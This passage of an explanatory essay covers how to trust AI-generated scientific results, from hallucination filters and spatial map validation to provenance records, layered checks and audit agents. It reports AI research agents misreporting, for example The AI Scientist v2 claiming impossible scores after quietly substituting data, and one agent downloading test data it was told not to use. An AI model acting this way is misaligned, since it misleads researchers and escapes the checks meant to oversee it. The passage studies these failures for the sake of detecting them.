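$$\text{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \overline{\hat{x}_0}\right)^2$$

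Here $\hat{x}_0^{(t)}$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $\overline{\hat{x}_0}$ is its average over steps $T_1$ to $T_2$. A high score suggests a hallucination, and the filter discards samples that score above a threshold.

The filter caught about 95% of the hallucinations in synthetic data but did less well on the generated photographs of hands. There it removed 80% of the 40 faulty hands (about 32) and 19% of the 88 normal ones (about 17). If only ten of 1,000 weather maps were faulty, a filter with these rates would remove eight of them along with about 188 good maps.

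The best range of steps also differed between datasets. It was the last 15 or 20 steps for the clustered points and an early stretch for the pictures of shapes. Anyone adapting the filter to rainfall would need maps already known to be true or false to choose the range and the threshold. The filter also can't catch a false storm that appears early in the network's predictions and doesn't change after that.

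Rathkopf's objection that filtering can throw away discoveries also applies here, because a real but unfamiliar kind of storm might make the estimate fluctuate just as a false one does. This is a strong argument against deleting the flagged maps automatically, but a weaker one against flagging them, since a forecaster could set them aside and check whether a physics-based model can produce the same storm.

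RODS, a method by Tian and colleagues, tries to detect faults in samples and repair them without retraining the network. At each step, the software compares the half-finished image with slightly altered versions of it. If the network's output changes abruptly between them, the software treats the step as risky. It then calculates the next step from the most unstable of the altered versions, which makes the process more cautious.

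Tian and colleagues tested RODS on pictures of animal faces, human faces and hands. Lab members had labelled 40 of the 1,080 human faces as faulty. RODS detected 29 of those and visibly improved nine, without making any picture worse. At that threshold, it also flagged just under 20% of the normal faces, or up to about 200. On hands, a much more sensitive threshold caught 165 of 169 faulty pictures, but RODS reduced the share of faulty hands only from 19.4% to 14.3%.

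Lab members could judge these repairs by eye, which nobody can do for a rainfall map. RODS might make an implausible map plausible, but that wouldn't show that the rain fell where the new map puts it.

### Why AlphaFold's confidence score works

AlphaFold 3 gives each part of a protein a confidence score, called pLDDT, which is one of the more successful such scores in science. According to Rathkopf, the part of the network that calculates the score learned to predict how generated structures differ from experimentally determined ones, so it can detect errors that the part generating the structures keeps making.

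The developers then tested the score on proteins that were not in the training data. Low scores correctly identified the shapeless stretches where AlphaFold 3 tends to hallucinate. This test makes the score useful, because a confidence score is itself a prediction, and an untested one could be wrong in the same places as the structure.

Developers could build something similar for rainfall by training a second network to predict the difference between downscaled maps and gauge readings. It might work well across Europe, but in a mountain range with no gauges, the second network would also be working outside its training data. It could give a basin there a high score because its training data had no examples of the errors that occur in that range.

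### Why random test sites flatter a map

Researchers usually test a map by holding back a random tenth of the observations, training the model on the rest and comparing its predictions with the observations they held back. This test can be too easy, because nearby places tend to be alike. If two frog records come from the same pond and the ecologist holds back one of them, the model can predict it from the other without having learned anything about what frogs need.

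Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used forest surveys from five central African countries, covering 11.8 million trees, to calculate the mass of living wood in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest to predict this biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. They tested it first by holding back squares at random, and then by dividing the squares into 44 geographical clusters and holding back a whole cluster at a time.

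| Test | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random squares held back | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters held back | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82 |

The model explains more than half of the variation in biomass according to the first test, but is barely better than using the average for every square according to the second.

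Ploton and colleagues also held back single squares and removed all training data within a chosen distance of each one. With no data removed, $R^2$ was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres.

A model that received only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one with satellite and climate data. The satellite and climate data were also enough to work out where a square was to within about 25 kilometres. The model given these data had probably used them to identify each square's location and filled in values from neighbouring squares, which would explain why it worked near the surveys but failed far from them.

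A common check would have missed this. Modellers often look at whether neighbouring places have similar errors, which would suggest that the model lacks an important variable. The errors showed no such pattern after the random test.

Map makers know about this problem but can't always avoid it. *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest* presents biomass maps for all of Africa and reports an $R^2$ of 0.85 against airborne laser measurements. It warns that this figure may be too optimistic because the measurements lie close to the training data. $R^2$ was 0.70 against field plots. The two comparisons used different kinds of measurement, so distance from the training data may explain only part of the gap.

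### The dispute over spatial blocks

Ploton and colleagues call random testing inherently invalid for maps. Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 that spatial blocks are not the right way to test a map's accuracy either. Blocks can introduce their own bias, because predicting the middle of a large empty block may be harder than predicting most of the real map.

The forest figures show how much this matters. Suppose the typical error is 57 tonnes per hectare near the surveys and 82 far from them. If 80% of a map's area is near a survey, the error for the whole map is

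$$\sqrt{0.8\times 57^2 + 0.2\times 82^2} \approx 63$$

The random test's error estimate of 56.5 would be somewhat too low, and the block test's estimate of 77.5 would be much too high. If only 20% of the area were near a survey, the true error would be about 78, almost exactly the block test's estimate.

The surest solution is to choose test sites at random from the entire area of the map and measure them. Their average error is a fair estimate for the whole map, regardless of how the training data are distributed or how similar neighbouring places are. Meyer and Pebesma accept this in their 2022 paper but doubt that anyone will ever collect such a sample worldwide for data that require digging up soil or counting worms. When only existing records are available, they recommend test folds that resemble the map's actual prediction task. For example, if most cells are 50 kilometres from the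 nearest record, the held-back records should also be about 50 kilometres from the training data.

The choice of test therefore depends on the question:

| Question | What to hold back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the whole map? | Sites chosen at random from the map's entire area | Someone has to visit them |
| How accurate is it, given only clustered records? | Records as far from the training data as the map's cells are | The records may contain no gaps that large |
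| Will the model work in a new region? | One entire region at a time | The new region may differ more than the old ones do from each other |
| Will it work in later decades? | The most recent years | The future may be warmer than any of them |

The second limit is the most serious for global maps. If all the records come from one cluster, no way of splitting them can test how well the model performs 1,000 kilometres away. With a few clusters, the ecologist can test larger distances, but she has only a few independent examples of each distance.

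The design of the test also changes the area of applicability. In one simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 sampling points in tight groups around 50 locations. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019 but a small area of applicability, because each held-back point had a very similar point in the training data. Holding back whole groups gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. Applying the smaller estimate to the larger area would understate the error there.

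### Tests with a known answer

When real observations are missing, scientists can test a method on simulated data. For example, the ecologist could create a virtual frog that lives wherever July rainfall exceeds 150 mm and the temperature is between 8 and 14 °C. She would then generate records of it only near the roads and trails where people found the real frogs, train the same kind of model on those records, and compare the model's map with the range defined by her rule. She could also add five false records and see how much the map changes.

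This test can reveal a fault anywhere on the map, including basins no biologist has visited. If the model fails even for a frog with such simple needs, she shouldn't trust it with the real one. Success is weaker evidence, because the virtual frog has no diseases or competitors and responds only to variables she thought of.

Climate scientists can do something similar by treating a simulation as the real world. They train a downscaling method only on the simulation's years from 1980 to 2020, then use it to predict the fine-scale rainfall of 2080. The simulation already includes the rainfall for 2080, so they can measure the method's error in a climate warmer than the training data. Legasa and colleagues tested emulators in much the same way, comparing them with a regional climate model up to 2100.

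Repeating the test with several climate models gives a range of errors, which could serve as the past errors in conformal prediction. With 19 models, the largest of the 19 errors would give a 95% interval for 2080 if the real Earth were one more model of the same kind. That condition doesn't hold, because many climate models share code and represent clouds in similar ways, so they can all be wrong in the same way. The interval would only measure how well the method carries over from one simulated future to another.

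### An order for unmeasured places

For the frogs' basin, the best first check is distance from the training data. It requires no observations from the basin, only its climate and the conditions at the recorded sites. An index of 1.3 shows that the published error doesn't apply there, but not whether the map is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The ecologist should leave the basin blank or mark it as unknown.

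The second check is to compare the model's predictions with observations held back from training. This measures the size of the error, which the index alone does not, but only for gaps as large as those she can create within her own records. If the wettest warm site differs from all the others as much as the basin does, she can hold it back and see how well the model predicts it. One site is too little evidence to generalize from, though. With a virtual frog, she could repeat the test hundreds of times, but it would be less realistic.

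The model's own uncertainty estimate is the last thing to check. A high spread or a low confidence score is still a useful warning, but a low spread or a high confidence score adds little in places where nobody has been able to test it. These estimates may be most useful for planning fieldwork. *Expanding agroforestry can increase nitrate retention* recommends future measurements in the regions where its results are most uncertain, and a map of the dissimilarity index could be used the same way. The ecologist would learn more about the basin from a rain gauge and a sound recorder in one wet, warm valley than from another hundred roadside frog records.

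## Can a record of how data were made show whether to trust them?

A dissimilarity index can show the ecologist that the frogs' basin is unlike the places in the training data, but not how an agent arrived at 210 mm of rain. For that she needs the figure's provenance, recorded in enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis and compare the results.

### What a second person needs

A usable record of the rainfall analysis has four parts:

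- the exact version of every dataset, with a checksum, which is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if anyone alters a value
- the agent's code and the versions of the software it ran on
- every tool call, with its settings and the response
- a log of the whole session, including failed downloads and abandoned attempts.

Giving the same request to the same agent is not a proper rerun because, as Kuznetsov and colleagues point out, a language model can produce different output even at settings that should prevent this. They want the code, software and data to be rerunnable instead, with results that agree within a stated tolerance. If the table lists 210.0 mm and the rerun gives 210.1 mm, the difference may be rounding, but a result of 190 mm means something is wrong with the table or the record.

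The record should also show whether the agent received all the data it requested. In the group's climate-risk system, a request for a period that ended in the future returned only the data available so far. The tool reported full coverage and stored the incomplete file under the full range of dates, so later requests would have returned the same file. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a delivery manifest, a list of what the agent requested, what arrived and what is missing.

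These records quickly become too long to read. One audited run of the climate-risk system contained 2,340 logged events, which would take 39 hours to read at a minute each.

### Five layers of checks

A stored record mainly helps after the analysis has finished. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore make it the last of five layers:

1. **Code inspection before the run.** A program scans the agent's code for known mistakes, such as mixing calendars, averaging grid cells without weighting them by area, or typing results directly into the script. It blocks faulty code and explains the problem so that the agent can repair it.
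2. **Tested tools.** The agent uses functions that already handle units, land masks and calendars correctly. It can bypass them only with an explicit override, which goes into the log.
3. **Checks during the run.** Software tests intermediate results, for example for new gaps or impossible values.
4. **Independent review.** Agents built on other families of language model criticise the method and the result. They have to base their verdict on rerunning the code and on the results of the earlier checks.
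5. **A stored record.** The system saves the data versions, software, code and tool calls in a standard format alongside the result.

Moving rainfall data to a coarser grid shows how one layer of checks can catch an error that another misses. Suppose a coarse cell covers a three-by-three block of fine cells, and a storm drops 45 mm on one corner cell while the others stay dry. The block's average is 5 mm. But bilinear interpolation, a common method, would estimate the rain at the centre of the block and give 0 mm. The code runs without an error, and a dry day is plausible. Inspecting the code could reveal that the method is unsuitable for rain. If it didn't, a check during the run could catch the error by comparing the total rainfall before and after the change of grid.

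Each layer also has gaps. A scan for random-number functions would catch the fabricated climate data described earlier, but it would miss a believable rainy season that an agent generated from a sine curve. Reviewers can also fail together. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent made a group's answers less accurate and increased the group's agreement on wrong answers, so they tie the review to rerunning the code rather than relying on a vote.

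Some useful rules are simple. One agent downloaded the same temperature field five times and calculated nothing from it. The system now fails any agent that retrieves data three or more times without calculating a statistic. The group also insists that agents be allowed to answer "unknown", because a blocked agent without that option has a reason to look for another way to produce a number.

Only the second layer has been evaluated in a controlled comparison. In the hydrology test by Zhou and colleagues, models did far better with tested tools than with their own code. CMIP-Forge uses all five layers, but Kuznetsov and colleagues do not report how many errors the full set catches or how often it blocks sound code.

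### Labels that state what a dataset is

Code inspection can't catch every invalid comparison, because two files can be correct but unsuitable to use together. Kuznetsov and colleagues want datasets to include instructions that software can read. They call such data AWARE, for actionable, well-described, auditable, recipe-equipped and epistemically labelled. An agent should be able to get the data without a person clicking through a website, read the units and grid, identify the exact version and run a supplied loading script. The "epistemic" label shows whether the data are model output, a reanalysis, a satellite estimate or direct measurements, and what they may be compared with.

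The group sketches a label for a simulation of sea surface temperature. The label classifies the data as output from a free-running model, so users may compare them with observations statistically, but not year by year. A comparison with a reanalysis carries a warning about bias. The label also lists a known fault, a drift between 1850 and 1870 that users should exclude or correct.

A similar label on a reanalysis could forbid subtracting it from a climate model's projection, the mistake that once produced spurious warming in the group's work. Labels could also state which questions the data can be used to answer. One of the group's systems reported a drought frequency of 0.30 events a year, based on one run of each of three models. The figure was the same under two emissions scenarios, and a review treated it as noise. Another report contained conclusions about daily extremes based on monthly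 averages. Software with access to the number of simulations and the time step could have blocked both results.

Nobody has yet tested whether the labels reduce errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose giving the same agent ordinary data in one condition and labelled data in the other, then counting silent errors, justified refusals and false alarms. A third condition in which software enforces the labels would be worth adding, because an agent may read a label without acting on it, as GPT-5 did with its description of the river-basin data.

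Labels also take a lot of work to write. For one archive, the group had to rewrite 1,768 terse descriptions of variables, experiments and models in plain language, partly by inferring what the producers had meant. Language models can draft these descriptions, but experts still have to review them and settle disputes. A rule to use only fully labelled data would also exclude many old field surveys, which may be the only frog records from a remote valley. And a label can only contain what somebody knows, so if nobody has measured rain in the mountains, it won't show that the reanalysis is 70 mm too wet there.

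### Flaws that a finished paper hides

There is better evidence that records help reviewers find mistakes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Each system had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented for the study so that neither system could have seen it in training.

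In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%. It had used a subset of the supplied data or a dataset it had made itself, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the substitution. The experimenters could tell that these scores were wrong only because they knew the highest score possible, and nobody would know that limit for real rainfall data.

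Luo's group then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw in such projects. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they planted it by hand. To plant a data leak, for instance, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. They gave the model instructions for one flaw at a time, and it answered yes or no.

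| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused performance measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Kuznetsov and colleagues quote 55% and 82% for this experiment, but Luo and colleagues report lower figures. By both accounts, the classifier did little better than chance when it had only the paper.

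This is unsurprising for selected results, because the evidence is in the runs the paper leaves out. In a separate test, Luo's group gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and swapped their test scores, so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. The system never chose that project before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. The resulting paper would show one good score and none of the rejected candidates.

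Even with the full record, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, it would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones. It could help an editor decide which papers to check first, but not which to reject. The experiment supplied the logs and code together, so it's unclear which helped more. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because a reviewer won't know which kind to look for and the log may contain no trace of them.

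### Agents that audit other agents

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed to be audited. A scientist can choose or edit the hypothesis before each round of automated work. The system saves its full state after every query and keeps earlier versions of its code, so a user can return to any step. Separate language-model agents, called *audit agents*, search this record and answer questions about it. One version can only read the record, while another can also run new analyses but writes to a separate folder, leaving the original unchanged.

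The first test was automatic. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report that their system had written about classifying variable stars. They falsified 25 of the claims, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections. An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the false claims. The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

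where $P$ is the share of flagged claims that were false and $R$ is the share of false claims that the auditor flagged. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 and wrongly flags one true claim scores 0.96. With the research record, the auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268.

The same auditor did less well with the records of two other systems. The record of one, Kosmos, included notebooks and transcripts for each part of its work. One falsified claim gave the coverage of the stars in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits noticed. The true value was in another file, which the relevant summary cited without repeating the number. The other system was a general coding agent. All three audits of its record missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The record contained the evidence,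 but it was scattered across separate experiments.

These results suggest that a well-organised record is much more useful to an auditor than a folder of logs. But they come from the developers of the winning system, and the false claims differed in difficulty between systems. Queen and colleagues adjusted for the difference in difficulty and found that their system kept its lead. They also stress that the test measures how well an auditor finds errors in a record, not whether the research is scientifically correct. Every planted falsehood contradicted something in the files, so the test does not show whether an auditor would catch an error that contradicts nothing in them, such as a wet bias in the reanalysis.

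In the second test, eight people had an hour to review a paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and an audit agent. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the four without it found one in total. Of the 33 problems reported by the group with the agent, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of the 21 reported by the other group.

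The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and even the group with the audit agent missed about 90% of the planted errors. The other group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the record and how much from simply having an AI assistant. A third group with an ordinary AI assistant, the paper and the code would help separate the two.

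In the most persuasive case, an audit agent caught an error that nobody had planted. It found that the research system had downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task despite instructions not to, and it identified the round in which this happened. Queen's group restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download and continued. Without the saved states, they might have had to discard the whole project.

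### A faithful rerun repeats the mistake

Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful rerun reproduces the original bugs. If the ecologist's script averages the wrong rectangle, every such rerun will return the same 210 mm.

A study of immune cells by Queen's group contains a similar mistake. The agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was copied. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" became one family, although many are unrelated. The code worked as intended, and a rerun would have produced the same families. An audit later found the mistake, which had compromised the conclusion of that round.

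A second person should therefore change part of the analysis as well as repeat it. The same study had found that certain highly connected genes were often listed as potential drug targets. When the researchers reproduced the result with audit agents, they also accounted for how extensively each gene had been annotated. The association weakened, and only the part concerning small-molecule drugs held up. An exact rerun would have confirmed the original, stronger claim. For the rainfall table, the second person could draw the basin's outline from another map or replace the reanalysis with a satellite estimate.

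The record's reliability also depends on who writes it. If an agent summarises its own work, the summary can leave out a failed download, so the surrounding software should log each request and response automatically. Checksums can show that a file hasn't changed since somebody registered it, but not that its contents were true at the time, so a consultant who registers invented gauge readings will still have a valid checksum for them.

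### Detectors, credentials and reviewers for photographs

Wildlife photographs rarely come with any record of how they were made, so platforms may be tempted to run an AI-image detector over everything. The low share of fakes makes this impractical. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of iNaturalist's 610 million images were fake, and a detector caught 90% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true share is unknown, and so is the performance of any detector on these photographs. On these assumptions:

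| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 61,000 | about 55,000 |
| Genuine | about 609.9 million | about 6.1 million |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would be fake. At 30 seconds per image, checking them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

The same detector could be useful for a smaller set of records. Suppose a platform checked only the 10,000 records furthest outside a species' known range, and 1% of those were fake. The detector would flag 90 fakes and 99 genuine images, few enough for a small group of experts to check by hand. This check would have included the apparent red-winged blackbird in Brazil, but not an edit that turned one common local bird into another.

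Content credentials are cryptographically signed histories attached to files under an industry standard called C2PA. They can record which camera or program made an image and which edits followed, and the signature stops matching if someone alters the file without updating the history. Checking them doesn't involve guessing from the pixels, as using a detector does. But most photographs have no credentials, and software often strips them when people upload or copy an image, so their absence doesn't show that an image is fake. An accurate history can still mislead, for example if someone uses a camera that signs its files to photograph a generated picture on a screen.

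Neither method establishes whether the bird is correctly shown. A detector may flag harmless noise reduction, and a credential may list an AI edit without showing whether it changed the bird's markings. Reviewers are poor at spotting generated images by eye, as the tests with tissue and protein images showed, but they can compare the record with a range map, ask for the unedited original or look at other frames from the same burst. For a surprising record, asking for the original is probably the best first step, because it may show both whether software changed the picture and what the animal was.

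### What platforms and the law require

Platform rules mostly depend on people noticing a problem or admitting to an edit. iNaturalist relies on its users' flags and votes. eBird bans AI enhancement of photographs meant for the Macaulay Library, but it relies on photographers to comply. A photographer whose phone sharpens pictures automatically may not know there is an edit to declare.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect, with a short transition period for systems already on the market. The requirement doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. An "enhance" button that turns an oriole into a blackbird clearly makes a substantial change, but the same button may only brighten the next photograph. The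 mark can help a reviewer only if it survives copying and uploading.

GBIF is further from the photographer and largely relies on the organisations that supply its records to correct them. If iNaturalist downgrades a false record, the correction reaches GBIF only when the dataset is next updated, and never reaches copies already downloaded. GBIF gives each download a DOI, so another scientist can identify exactly which records the ecologist used and repeat her analysis, but any false frog records in that download remain there. Before she publishes, she should download the records again and check which ones have changed or disappeared.
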